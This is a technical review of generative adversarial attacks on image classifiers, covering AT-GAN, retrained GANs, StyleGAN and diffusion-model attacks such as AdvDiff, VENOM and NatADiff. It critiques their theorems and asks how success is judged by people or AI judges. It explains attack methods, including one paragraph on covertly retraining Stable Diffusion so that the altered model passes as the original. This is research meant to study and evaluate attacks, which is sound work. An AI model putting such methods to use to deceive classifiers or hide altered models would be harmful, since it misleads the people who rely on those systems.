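In a plot of the images by Wang and colleagues, AT-GAN's digits fall into separate groups by class, much as real test digits do, while those from the other attacks are mixed together. This indirect evidence makes it less likely that the generator ignores the intended label altogether. The plot cannot show how many individual digits people would misread, and the distance loss would tend to keep the groups apart anyway, because it holds each image near a reference of its own class.

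The first version of the paper reported results for more kinds of training and for transfer. In the transfer test, Wang and colleagues generated images to fool Model A and then tested them on Model C, a somewhat larger convolutional network. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified.

| Training of the network under test | PGD against Model A | AT-GAN against Model A | PGD, transferred to Model C | AT-GAN, transferred to Model C |
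|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 71.5% |
| Adversarial, basic method | 85.1% | 98.6% | 6.5% | 17.3% |
| Adversarial, with examples from several other models | 91.3% | 96.3% | 4.1% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial, with PGD examples | 5.9% | 93.3% | 4.1% | 15.6% |

AT-GAN's images transferred worse than PGD's to a network with ordinary training. They transferred better than PGD's to the defended versions of Model C, but at least 82% of them still failed. The revised paper describes the transferability as moderate. As with the latent search, most of the mistakes seem specific to the network the attacker trained against, so an attacker without access to the target would gain little from AT-GAN if the target had any of these defences.

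### Are the images "non-constrained"?

The first version called AT-GAN's output "truly unrestricted". The revision introduced a new term, *non-constrained adversarial examples*, for images "generated entirely from scratch without any constraint", and placed them above the other two classes:

$$\mathcal{A}_p \subset \mathcal{A}_u \subset \mathcal{A}_n$$

To get this order, Wang and colleagues redefined $\mathcal{A}_u$ as the images that a search near a given latent vector can find. Song and colleagues looked for their examples this way, but they defined the class differently.

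Their definition reverses the order of the last two classes. A successful AT-GAN image is a realistic image that people and the target model label differently, so it belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. A misclassified digit that somebody wrote by hand also belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$, but AT-GAN's generator may be unable to produce it. The successful images from any one AT-GAN generator are therefore a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$, normally a small one.

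The redefinition also makes the first inclusion doubtful. If $\mathcal{A}_u$ contains only what a generator can produce from nearby latent vectors, a test image with specks of noise belongs to it only if the generator can produce that digit with those specks.

AT-GAN also constrains its images, using a distance loss that pulls each one towards the image the original generator makes from the same $z$ and $y$. This penalises movement away from a random starting image, much as the latent search penalises movement away from a random starting vector.

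Measurements in the first version suggest how strong the pull is. Against Model A with PGD training, AT-GAN's supposedly unconstrained images were on average 4.99 away from their references in the $\ell_2$ norm, closer than PGD's perturbed images were to the test digits they were made from (6.08). Both distances are large for a digit, and Wang and colleagues note that the shapes of AT-GAN's digits do not exactly match those of the references.

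The claim still has some merit. The pull applies during training and on average, so no individual image has to stay within a fixed distance of its reference, and the generator accepts any latent vector. The reference is not based on a photograph or scan either. AT-GAN's images are from-scratch adversarial examples if people classify them correctly, but their training objective is much closer to a perturbation attack's than the name implies.

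### The theorem about the two distributions

The revised paper also claims that AT-GAN learns a distribution of adversarial images very close to that of real data. Part of the support is a theorem about the two generators. Let $p_o$ be the probability distribution of the original generator's images and $p_a$ that of the copy's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

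$$KL(p_a \| p_o) = \int p_a(x) \log \frac{p_a(x)}{p_o(x)}\, dx$$

The KL divergence $KL(p_a \| p_o)$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if $p_a$ gives positive probability to a set of images that has zero probability under $p_o$. According to Theorem 1, if $L_d$ is below $\epsilon$ for every $z$ and $y$, then $KL(p_a \| p_o)$ tends to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

A simple case shows that this is false. Suppose there is no noise $\rho$ and both generators ignore their latent vectors. The original always produces the same picture, and the copy always produces that picture with one pixel brighter by $\delta$. The distance between their images is $\delta$, which can be arbitrarily small. Yet $p_a$ puts all its probability on a picture that the original never produces, so the KL divergence is infinite for every $\delta$ above zero.

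The proof fails in the step from images to densities. Two images made from the same $z$ are close, but it doesn't follow that the two probability densities are close at every point. A density describes how often images of a certain kind occur, and a slight shift of all the images can change its value at a point from large to zero.

The next lemma in the proof is also wrong. It states that if two densities $p$ and $q$ differ by less than $\epsilon$ everywhere, then $KL(p \| q)$ tends to zero with $\epsilon$. On the interval from 0 to 1, let $p$ equal $\epsilon/2$ on the left half and $2 - \epsilon/2$ on the right half, and let $q$ equal 0 on the left half and 2 on the right. They differ by $\epsilon/2$ at every point, but $p$ gives some probability to the left half and $q$ gives none, so the divergence is infinite however small $\epsilon$ is. The proof does not cover places where $q$ is much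 smaller than $p$, where $\log(p/q)$ can grow without limit.

Real generators are somewhat like the two fixed pictures. A latent vector has far fewer numbers than an image, so the images a generator can produce form a thin surface in the space of all images. Two such surfaces can be extremely close together yet hardly touch.

A weaker statement is true. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is, roughly, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the images of one to obtain the other. Pairing the images that the generators make from the same $z$ and $y$ is one way of moving them, so without the noise

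$$W(p_a, p_o) \le \mathbb{E}\,\|G_a(z,y) - G_o(z,y)\|_2 < \epsilon.$$

Even this would not help the attack much. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the copy's images approach the original's, and the target model eventually classifies both the same way. The attack would then succeed only on images that the target model already misclassified. AT-GAN works because its images stay some distance from their references, with measured averages of 4 to 6. With the noise included, even a distance loss near zero would not make the copy match the original, because the copy would be trained to match a noisy version of it.

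According to a companion theorem, the first stage reproduces the distribution of the real data if training reaches its global optimum. The proof assumes that the best critic outputs 1 wherever real images are at least as common as generated ones and 0 elsewhere. Such a critic has a slope of 0 except at sudden jumps, but the gradient penalty in the same objective pushes the slope towards 1, so this is not the best critic for that objective. Neither theorem therefore supports the claim about real data, and the evidence for it has to come from the pictures and the experiments.

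### Retraining without a reference image

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) independently developed a similar attack without the distance loss in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They argued that AT-GAN's loss prevents the generator from being truly unrestricted but does not guarantee that its images fall within a fixed distance of a realistic one. They also objected that Wang and colleagues had assumed that every label was correct. The revision of AT-GAN added experiments on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA to the original ones on MNIST, but it did not add human labels.

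Dunn and colleagues start from a trained GAN and keep training both of its networks. The discriminator goes on judging whether the images look real, and the generator's loss gains a second part. For an untargeted attack, this is the target model's score for the intended label minus its highest score for any other label:

$$l_{\text{attack}} = f_y(g(z,y)) - \max_{c \ne y} f_c(g(z,y))$$

It is negative when the target model gets the image wrong. No image has a partner that it must resemble.

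Simply adding this to the ordinary loss worked badly. When Dunn and colleagues compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the generator's weights, they found that these became almost opposite as training went on. A change that made the images more misleading tended to make them less realistic. Starting from a GAN that already produced good images reduced the conflict. They also replaced the sum with a product, $s(l_{\text{ordinary}}) \cdot s(l_{\text{attack}})$, where

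$$s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The function $s$ rises linearly above zero and flattens out below it, so the generator gains little by making an image that already misleads the target model mislead it more strongly. The attack could still dominate training, leaving nearly every image misclassified and many of them unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore used the combined loss only in a randomly chosen share of the training steps and the ordinary loss in the rest. A larger share produces more misclassified images but makes the images less realistic.

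Dunn and colleagues tested the result on the MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had certified, and paid crowd workers to label the images. In the untargeted attack, people gave the intended label to 80% of the images that the network misclassified. Song and colleagues had reached 88.8% against the same network. If people also gave the intended label to 80% of AT-GAN's misclassified images, its 91.4% would fall to about 73%, though the distance loss might well preserve labels better or worse than a discriminator does.

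Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had earlier trained a network to generate adversarial digits. According to Dunn and colleagues, its success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% when only digits that people could probably read were counted.

Dunn and colleagues also sampled the same kind of GAN without adversarial training, a comparison missing from the work on latent search. It produced far fewer misclassified images, and people gave the intended label to only 66% of them. Many of these apparent successes were therefore badly drawn digits that could reasonably be given another label. Adversarial retraining increased both the number of misclassified images and the share that were real mistakes by the network, which is good evidence that the method does more than collect a generator's failures.

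Judges could usually tell that the images were synthetic. When they had to choose between a real digit and a generated one, they took the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Song and colleagues' images. Perfect imitations would be chosen 50% of the time.

An attacker can also retrain the generator in response to a defence. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on the generator's images and then retrained the generator against the improved classifier. After 30 rounds, more than 80% of the retrained generator's images still fooled the classifier. Adversarial training soon defeated Song and colleagues' search, which keeps its generator fixed.

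Dunn and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet by retraining BigGAN, then the leading image generator for that dataset. Within 40 training steps, the target classifier misclassified more than 99% of the generated images. Targeted attacks were harder, typically taking around 100 steps before the classifier gave the desired wrong label to more than 10% of the images. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, typically fell from 70 to 12. The human-checked rates come from MNIST, and after such a loss of quality it would be unsafe to assume that people would still recognize the intended class in most of the ImageNet images.

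### Retraining diffusion models

Later work has applied the idea to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that retrains Stable Diffusion v2, a text-to-image model, so that the classifier Inception-v3 misclassifies its images. The retrained weights may differ from the original ones by at most 0.05 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The experiments measure how much the images change by comparing the two models' outputs from the same random seed, with 100 images for each of ten classes. The original model's image serves much the same purpose as AT-GAN's reference. The limit on the weights is new, and it suits an attacker who wants to pass the altered model off as the original.

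Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, change the training data instead of the loss. They perturb real images to make adversarial examples, then train a diffusion model on those examples. The model learns to produce new adversarial images that do not correspond directly to any real one. Because the attack on the classifier happens before the generator is trained, the generator never needs the classifier's gradients. Source inputs are still needed, but only as training data.

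## What did newer image generators change?

The GANs of 2018 produced digits, house numbers and small faces, and BigGAN lost much of its image quality when Dunn and colleagues retrained it for ImageNet. Later generators let attackers make large, detailed pictures without retraining anything. They also have more adjustable inputs than a single latent vector, so attackers can choose more precisely what to change.

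### The style and noise inputs of StyleGAN

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) bases its attack on StyleGAN, which can generate faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A small network inside StyleGAN converts the latent vector into *style variables* for each layer of the generator. In a model of bedrooms, styles in the first layers set the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers select the furniture, and those in the last layers control colours and materials. Each layer also receives random *noise variables*, which affect only small details.

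The attack draws these inputs at random, generates an image, and then adjusts the style variables $u$, the noise variables $\eta$, or both. Each step lowers the classifier's loss $J$ for a wrong answer $t$:

$$u \leftarrow u - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_u J(f(g(u,\eta)),\, t)\big)$$

The rule for $\eta$ has the same form but a larger step size. In an untargeted attack, $t$ is the class with the lowest probability at the start. Unlike the loss in Song and colleagues' search, this loss has no term that preserves the label and no penalty for distance. The image stays near its starting point because the attack stops as soon as the classifier errs, after about four to nine steps on average.

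Poursaeed and colleagues attacked classifiers of scenes, cars, cats and gender, as well as an object detector and a model for *semantic segmentation*, which assigns a class to every pixel. For segmentation, they used a different generator, which draws a scene from a map of the classes, so the map supplies the true labels. The segmentation model labelled 67.9% of pixels correctly on ordinary images and 2.7% on images from the tenth step of the attack.

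Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 images of scenes, cars and cats. The majority chose the intended label for 99.7% of the images with altered noise and 98.7% of those with altered style. These rates are well above the 84% to 91% that Song and colleagues reported, probably because StyleGAN generates better images and a few small steps change them only slightly. Workers also took 74.3% of the noise-based images and 70.8% of the style-based ones for real photographs, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images.

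Nobody checked the labels of the faces, where a check mattered most. Poursaeed and colleagues observe that the attack made some women's faces more masculine and removed some men's beards. If the task is to recognise gender, such changes may make the classifier's new answer reasonable.

When Poursaeed and colleagues added their adversarial images to the training data, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 88.9% to 89.5% for scenes, from 95.7% to 96.2% for faces and from 67.9% to 69.3% for segmentation. Training on small perturbations usually lowers this accuracy. When they trained on images from Song and colleagues' search, accuracy on that method's datasets fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. They attribute their improvement to the realism of their images, and left out any that took too many steps to make.

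This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The paper compares the retrained classifiers only with the original ones, so unaltered StyleGAN images might have helped just as much. It also gives the original scene classifier's accuracy as 87.7% in one place and 88.9% in another, a gap twice the size of the improvement.

### Three places to attack a diffusion model

At each step, a diffusion model's network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes part of it, until a clean picture remains after perhaps a few hundred steps. Developers train the network on real images to which they have added known amounts of noise.

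The network also receives the intended label or a text prompt. A technique called *classifier-free guidance* strengthens the effect of this input. Let $x_k$ be the image with $k$ steps to go, and let $e$ be the network's noise estimate. The network makes one estimate with the label $y$ and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{e} = e(x_k) + w\,\big[e(x_k, y) - e(x_k)\big]$$

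With $w = 1$, this is simply the estimate with the label. A larger $w$ makes the image follow the label more strictly.

Without retraining the generator, an attacker can change the starting noise, push the image towards a wrong answer during the denoising steps, or alter the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the label or prompt. Many of the attacks use Stable Diffusion, which runs these steps on a compressed version of the picture and then decodes the result into pixels, so the attacker also has to compute gradients through the decoder.

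### Guiding each step towards a wrong answer

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add a small push after each ordinary step:

$$x^*_{k-1} = x_{k-1} + s\,\sigma_k^2\,\nabla_{x_{k-1}} \log f(t \mid x_{k-1})$$

Here $f(t \mid x)$ is again the target model's confidence in the wrong answer $t$, $\sigma_k$ is the size of the random noise that the sampler adds at that step, and $s$ sets the strength of the push.

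The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Without an attack, the next image follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. To favour images that the target model calls $t$, multiply this distribution by $f(t \mid x)$. If $\log f$ is roughly linear near $\mu$, with gradient $h$, the exponent of the product is

$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + h\cdot(x-\mu) = -\frac{\|x-\mu-\sigma_k^2 h\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \text{constant}.$$

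This is another normal distribution, with its mean shifted by $\sigma_k^2 h$. So when $s = 1$, the push is the correction given by Bayes' theorem. Dai and colleagues used this version for handwritten digits. For ImageNet they used a faster sampler that adds no new noise, in which the gradient changes the noise estimate instead.

The calculation does not account for what people see in the image, so only the diffusion model's conditioning on $y$ keeps the image from becoming a real example of $t$. The calculation also assumes that the target model's outputs are meaningful on half-finished images, although an ordinary classifier has never been trained on them. Dai and colleagues found that the push had little effect in the early steps, when the image is mostly noise.

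Dai and colleagues also adjust the starting noise. After a run, they add the gradient at the finished image $x_0$ to the starting noise $x_T$, then run the sampler again. The derivation treats $\log f$ as linear from the finished image to pure noise, which is hard to justify, so this adjustment is better regarded as a heuristic. They report that the pushes during the steps already give a high success rate without it.

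AdvDiff reached a 99.8% success rate on ImageNet against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, but people checked whether images matched their intended labels only on MNIST. Twenty participants marked 102 of 1,000 AdvDiff digits as a different digit from the one intended, compared with 425 of 1,000 from a rerun of Song and colleagues' search. In Song and colleagues' own study, crowd workers read about 85% of the digits as intended, so the rerun may understate how well the earlier method works.

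*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also intervenes at each step, but with PGD-style perturbations. *VENOM* reduces the damage to the picture by stopping the push once the target model gives the wrong answer and resuming it if later steps restore the right one. It also averages each push with earlier ones. Together, these changes lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how far a set of images is from a reference set, from 36.1 to 14.5.

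### Changing what the prompt means

*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) optimises the embedding of the word that names the class and leaves the denoising steps unchanged. This succeeded much more often than optimising the image's latent or the whole encoded prompt.

The drawback is that this embedding also determines which object Stable Diffusion draws. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) describes a similar optimisation with the opposite aim. It adds one artificial word to the prompt "A photo of a" followed by a class, and adjusts that word's embedding to make the generator itself fail, which an attacker trying to fool a classifier has to avoid.

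When *VENOM* reran SD-NAE with ResNet-50 as the target, the images misled ResNet-50 55.2% of the time and three other classifiers between 50.9% and 61.5% of the time. An attack that exploits one network's particular mistakes should work best on that network, so these similar rates suggest that many of the images no longer showed the intended class. *VENOM* reaches the same conclusion from looking at the images and judges nearly half of those from SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser invalid.

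### Blending two classes

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, started from an observation about real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Such photographs often contain something that the classifier associates with another class, such as snowbanks beside a school bus that it takes for a snowplough. NatADiff therefore puts features of the wrong class into the picture on purpose. If the intended label is "burger" and the wrong answer is "banana", part of the guidance comes from the prompt "banana and burger". With equal weight $w$ on both prompts, the noise estimate becomes

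$$\hat{e} = e(x_k) + w\,\Big[(1-\mu)\big(e(x_k,y)-e(x_k)\big) + \mu\big(e(x_k,\,t\text{ and }y)-e(x_k)\big)\Big].$$

Collins and colleagues set $\mu = 0.2$, so four fifths of this guidance steers toward the burger alone. They chose a low value because larger ones sometimes produced the wrong object.

Like AdvDiff, the method pushes each step towards the wrong answer, but with two changes. The classifier receives an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy one, and the attack averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of that estimate. The averaging favours visible features over fragile pixel patterns, and it raised the average success rate across nine classifiers from 48.7% to 56.8%. Each image takes about 103 seconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for PGD.

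Collins and colleagues claim that their images resemble natural mistakes more closely than AdvDiff's do, but their results support this for only one of the two ways they chose the wrong answer. They measured the distance (FID) between their images and ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. For images made against ResNet-50 with a random wrong answer, the distance was 77.3, compared with 92.4 for AdvDiff. When the wrong answer was a class similar to the intended one, it was 95.9, slightly worse than AdvDiff's 92.7.

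### Noise or a photograph?

AdvDiff, SD-NAE and NatADiff start from random noise and need no source input. The StyleGAN attack also starts from random inputs, though Poursaeed and colleagues describe a variant that first finds style and noise values that reproduce a real photograph. AdvDiffuser and VENOM can start from either random noise or a photograph. VENOM starts from a photograph by running the sampler backwards until it has noise from which it can regenerate the photograph.

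Other attacks in the same comparisons can only edit an existing picture. Natural Color Fool changes a photograph's colours. DiffAttack perturbs its representation inside a diffusion model while keeping the result close to the original, and Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack alters its content more freely. Researchers often call these methods unrestricted, but Collins and colleagues point out that the source image limits what they can produce. Papers also use "natural" in different ways. *VENOM* uses it for images generated from noise, while Collins and colleagues define natural adversarial samples as natural images that a classifier gets wrong.

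An attack that starts from noise can still be much like a perturbation. Without the attack, the generator would have produced a picture from the same noise, and the attacked version may be almost the same. *VENOM* measures the similarity between the two pictures with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. The average was 0.88 for *VENOM*'s own images and 0.85 for AdvDiff's, but only 0.25 for SD-NAE's, because a new embedding changes the whole picture.

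Collins and colleagues argue that AdvDiff finds small perturbations of the image that the generator would have made anyway. As evidence, they report that cropping, rotating and removing colour from the images, then averaging the classifier's outputs, cut targeted AdvDiff's success rate from 99.6% to 35.2%, while NatADiff's fell only from 96.9% to 85.7%. AdvDiff's images still have no source input, but the attack behaves much like PGD applied to a freshly generated image.

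### Transfer, and the errors that need no attack

The next table shows how often images made to fool ResNet-50 misled that network, the older Inception-v3 network and a *vision transformer*, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer's size varies between papers. The NatADiff figures are for wrong answers chosen at random.

| Attack | Tested by | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
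|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | Dai and colleagues | 99.8% | 14.9% | 17.8% |
| AdvDiff | Collins and colleagues | 99.6% | 35.0% | 25.8% |
| AdvDiff | *VENOM* | 98.8% | 60.7% | 42.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | Dai and colleagues | 95.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | *VENOM* | 31.4% | 41.1% | 33.1% |
| SD-NAE | *VENOM* | 55.2% | 57.3% | 50.9% |
| VENOM | *VENOM* | 99.2% | 50.4% | 35.0% |
| NatADiff | Collins and colleagues | 96.9% | 60.1% | 36.8% |

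Three papers report that AdvDiff nearly always fools the network it targets, but their figures for its transfer to Inception-v3 are 15%, 35% and 61%. For AdvDiffuser, even the reported success rates against the target network differ by a factor of three. Those rates come from reruns with different generators and settings, so they provide little evidence of how well the original AdvDiffuser works.

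The choice of generator probably explains part of the disagreement. Dai and colleagues used a diffusion model that takes ImageNet labels directly, while the other two papers used Stable Diffusion with the class names as prompts. *VENOM* reports that, without any attack, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 40% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The rate rose to 72% after the researchers cut the list to 466 names, dropping ones such as "drake" and "black widow". They used ResNet-50 itself to decide which names to drop, so they may also have removed classes that were merely hard for it.

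Even after this filtering, 28% of the unattacked images would count as successes if any wrong answer counts, and AdvDiffuser's 31.4% is barely higher. The same problem affects *VENOM*'s comparison of its two starting points. Images that began as noise misled the vision transformer 35.0% of the time, compared with 17.2% for edited photographs. This difference may not reflect an advantage for synthesis, because the transformer may also have misread many of the generated images without an attack.

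The same caution applies to NatADiff's transfer rates. Collins and colleagues report that ResNet-50 misclassified 5.3% of ordinary photographs, but they give no error rate for unattacked pictures from Stable Diffusion. A fairer baseline is their run of AdvDiff with the same generator. AdvDiff's images misled the eight other classifiers between 25.8% and 35.0% of the time. That range is so narrow that many of these errors may come from the generator. NatADiff's range was 36.8% to 60.1%, so blending the classes does seem to improve transfer.

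The additional cases could still be either classifier mistakes or pictures that really contain a banana. Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 images each, all made to fool ResNet-50. They reported seeing the intended class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Most of the errors therefore probably don't come from pictures that show only the wrong object.

However, participants could not answer that they saw both classes, and a prompt like "banana and burger" could produce an image that shows both. The study also covered only 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000. When Collins and colleagues chose a similar class as the wrong answer, transfer to the vision transformer rose to 45.3%, but some of those errors were only confusions between similar dog breeds.

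### Which results reach current models?

These attacks clearly work on ImageNet classifiers when they have access to the target's gradients. NatADiff succeeded 98.5% of the time against ViT-H, a large vision transformer, although Collins and colleagues warn that visible defects in those images inflate the rates. The StyleGAN attack's main results on scenes, cars and cats come from tests on Inception-v3. Poursaeed and colleagues also tested 800 images of cars and cats on a ResNet-50 with a certified defence. It correctly classified 63.1% of ordinary images, 37.8% of those with altered noise and 21.7% of those with altered style. They left a fuller study of transfer for later work.

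The classifiers attacked in these papers are no longer new. AdvDiff and VENOM used ResNet-50 as their main ImageNet target, and even NatADiff's newest test model, MaxViT, dates from 2022. None of the three papers attacked a general-purpose model that takes both images and text. Such a model can describe a burger and a banana in the same picture, so an attack that relies on the model having to choose one label might not work on it.

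## How is success judged when there is no original?

A generated image has only an intended label. If the target model predicts a different one, the model may have misclassified the image, or the generator may have made an image that doesn't match the intended label. A perturbation attack largely avoids this ambiguity by reusing the source input's label.

### Whose mistake is it?

Even when both kinds of mistake are rare, the generator's can outnumber the classifier's. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class 2% of the time, and the classifier misreads 1% of the images that show the right class. Out of 10,000 images, 200 show the wrong class, and the classifier misreads 98 of the other 9,800. If it reads the 200 correctly, its answers differ from the intended labels on those too, which makes 298 disagreements. An attacker who kept all 298 as adversarial examples would be wrong about 200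 of them, or about two thirds, because in those the generator drew the wrong class and the classifier read it correctly.

A search changes both rates, because it can end at a 3 that the classifier misclassifies or at a picture that is no longer a 3. Suppose 60% of starting points lead to a misclassified 3 and 10% lead to a picture of something else. Six out of seven returned images are then genuine adversarial examples. If the class is harder to attack and only 10% of starting points lead to a misclassified 3, while the other rate stays at 10%, half of the returned images are cases where the generator failed to produce a 3.

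The digit 1 may be such a case. When Song and colleagues attacked the two certified networks, crowd workers accepted only about half of the images intended as a 1 (48.3% and 57.3%). These images were a tenth of the total but 39% and 38% of those the workers rejected.

### The argument that classifiers are usually to blame

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the classifier is more likely to have erred than the generator. It begins with a linear function that multiplies $m$ input numbers by a matrix to produce $n$ outputs. The entries of the matrix are random, independent of one another and at most $K$ in size. If no input number moves by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change per output is at most

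$$\epsilon K\left(m+4\sqrt{\frac{m^2\ln 2+m\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

This bound rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, for example 128 latent numbers and 784 pixels. A digit classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about $144\,\epsilon K$ for the generator and $1{,}612\,\epsilon K$ for the classifier, which is 11 times as large. A small change in latent space should therefore change the classifier's scores more than it changes the picture. Neither network is linear, so Song and colleagues treat each as roughly linear near a given input and assume that the resulting matrices also have bounded, independent entries. They say they have not rigorously proven this extension.

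The proposition is true but adds little. Each output is a sum of $m$ products, and a movement of at most $\epsilon$ changes each product by at most $\epsilon K$, so no output can change by more than $\epsilon K m$. This is already a valid bound, and the square root only loosens it. But the number of outputs appears only in the square root. Without the square root, the classifier's bound is about 6 times the generator's instead of 11 times.

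Both figures are also upper bounds, so a smaller one for the generator does not show that its output changes less. The comparison assumes the same $K$ for both networks, but a generator whose latent numbers have strong effects would have a large $K$. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a latent number that moves a stroke changes neighbouring pixels together.

A very small change to the picture could still change its label. Ten white pixels across the top can turn a 1 into a 7, yet they change the average pixel by only $10/784 \approx 0.013$. The argument also depends on the generator having drawn the right digit before the search moved. If it drew the wrong digit, a generator whose output barely changes with small movements will keep drawing that digit.

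The bound is the same for every digit because the sizes of the latent vector and the image don't depend on the label. Yet crowd workers accepted nearly all the images intended as an 8 and only about half of those intended as a 1. For most digits the mistake was usually the classifier's, but the evidence for this is the workers' judgments, not the proposition.

### Asking people

Song and colleagues tested their voting procedure on ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known label, so careless voting is unlikely to explain why workers rejected 11% to 13% of the adversarial digits. The "N/A" button matters most when there are few labels, because without it a worker guessing whether an unrecognisable face is female or male would match the intended label half the time.

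A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. All five workers chose the same label for only about 40% to 55% of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset. If Song and colleagues had required unanimity, as Brown and colleagues' contest does, their success rates could not have been much above 50%.

The choice of participants also affects the result. Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people to their first experiment and kept 74, partly because some failed tests of colour vision, comprehension or attention. They criticise earlier studies of adversarial images for typically omitting one or more such checks.

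Their participants rated how modified a photograph looked, not what it showed, and the two judgments can differ. People could usually tell that the digits made to attack the certified networks were synthetic, but most of those digits kept their intended label. Conversely, a perfectly realistic 8 is useless as an adversarial 3 because it shows the wrong digit.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes a study design that measures whether an artificial input is valid separately from whether it keeps its label, and checks automatic validators against pairs of human assessors. A validator would inflate an attack's success rate by accepting images people reject, and lower it by rejecting images people accept.

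### Asking another model

Using a second classifier to judge success takes little effort, but the classifier makes mistakes of its own. If the five other networks in Song and colleagues' transfer test had been used this way, each would have rejected between 5% and 23% of the noise-free digits that people had confirmed. The test does not show how many bad digits the networks would have accepted, because Song and colleagues had already removed those.

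Wang and colleagues point out that an auxiliary classifier can recognise an image even when it looks unrealistic to people, so Song and colleagues' method needs human evaluation. They did not apply this standard to their own method, AT-GAN. They judged realism by eye from sample pictures, marking unrealistic ones from either method with a red border, and did not adjust the success rates for such images.

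They also ran the latent search on Fashion-MNIST, which Song and colleagues had avoided because crowd workers find it harder to label. Against one adversarially trained network, the search scored 96.7% and AT-GAN 92.7%. Without human labels, we can't tell which method produced more genuine adversarial examples.

Another option is an image-text similarity score, usually from CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* that this limits the test to images on which the scoring model is reliable.

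One of their experiments supports the objection. They made pictures of vehicles to fool one version of CLIP, and it chose the wrong vehicle type out of four 97.5% of the time. The same pictures fooled five other versions of CLIP between 27.8% and 62.5% of the time. The pictures also fooled two small models that answer questions about images, LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, 22.2% and 35.1% of the time. Any of these models, if used as a judge, could make the same mistake as the target and so reject a genuine adversarial example.

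Fazlija and colleagues compared automatic judges with people directly, though they used altered photographs and asked whether the images looked modified. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the human participants rated the images on the same scale, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). GPT-4o agreed with the participants reasonably well about most attacks, but for the AdvPP attack its average rating was +0.50 while theirs was −0.52. A combined score from eight automatic quality measures did worse. It ranked Natural Color Fool first among six attacks, although people found that attack's images the least convincing.

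AI judges are appealing because they cost less than human ones. Rating a full set of images with GPT-4o cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people. Newer models may well be better judges, but researchers would still have to check their answers against people's when the task is naming what a generated image shows.

### Comparing each image with an unattacked one

Hu and colleagues propose a rule that does not need a judge for every image. For each adversarial image $x$, the method must also produce an *exemplar* $x'$, a similar image made without the attack. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier gets the exemplar right and the adversarial image wrong:

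$$\text{relative success} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } f(x') = y \text{ and } f(x) \ne y}{\text{number of pairs with } f(x') = y}$$

The exemplar partly serves as a source input, but a generator made it. The rule removes images that the classifier would have misclassified anyway.

They also address labels that are too specific. If a classifier mistakes a great white shark for a tiger shark, that is an error, but it is weak evidence that an attack succeeded. In a second task, they therefore use broader categories and count an error only if the classifier's answer falls outside the correct one.

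The table shows how much these choices matter, using average results over several classifiers for images made to fool ResNet-50. MI-FGSM is a perturbation method, and InSUR is Hu and colleagues' own attack.

| Attack | All misclassified images | Relative success | Relative success, broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 66.6% | 41.5% | 22.8% |
| SD-NAE | 62.9% | 47.4% | 31.8% |
| VENOM | 65.5% | 34.4% | 34.9% |
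| InSUR | 84.9% | 62.0% | 47.9% |

InSUR ranks first under every rule, but each of the other three attacks ranks second under one of them. The first two columns describe the same images, so the order changes between them only because success is counted differently. VENOM's rate drops by almost half because the classifiers had already misclassified many of its exemplars. The two rates imply that the classifiers recognised at most about 53% of the exemplars ($0.345/0.656$, ignoring differences between classifiers).

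However, the rule removes only errors that existed before the attack, not cases where the attack changes the image's true class. SD-NAE's images have a similarity to their exemplars of only 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.97 for VENOM's. Some of SD-NAE's successes may therefore be images that no longer show the intended class. Hu and colleagues report similarity scores to guard against this, but they did not ask people what the images showed.

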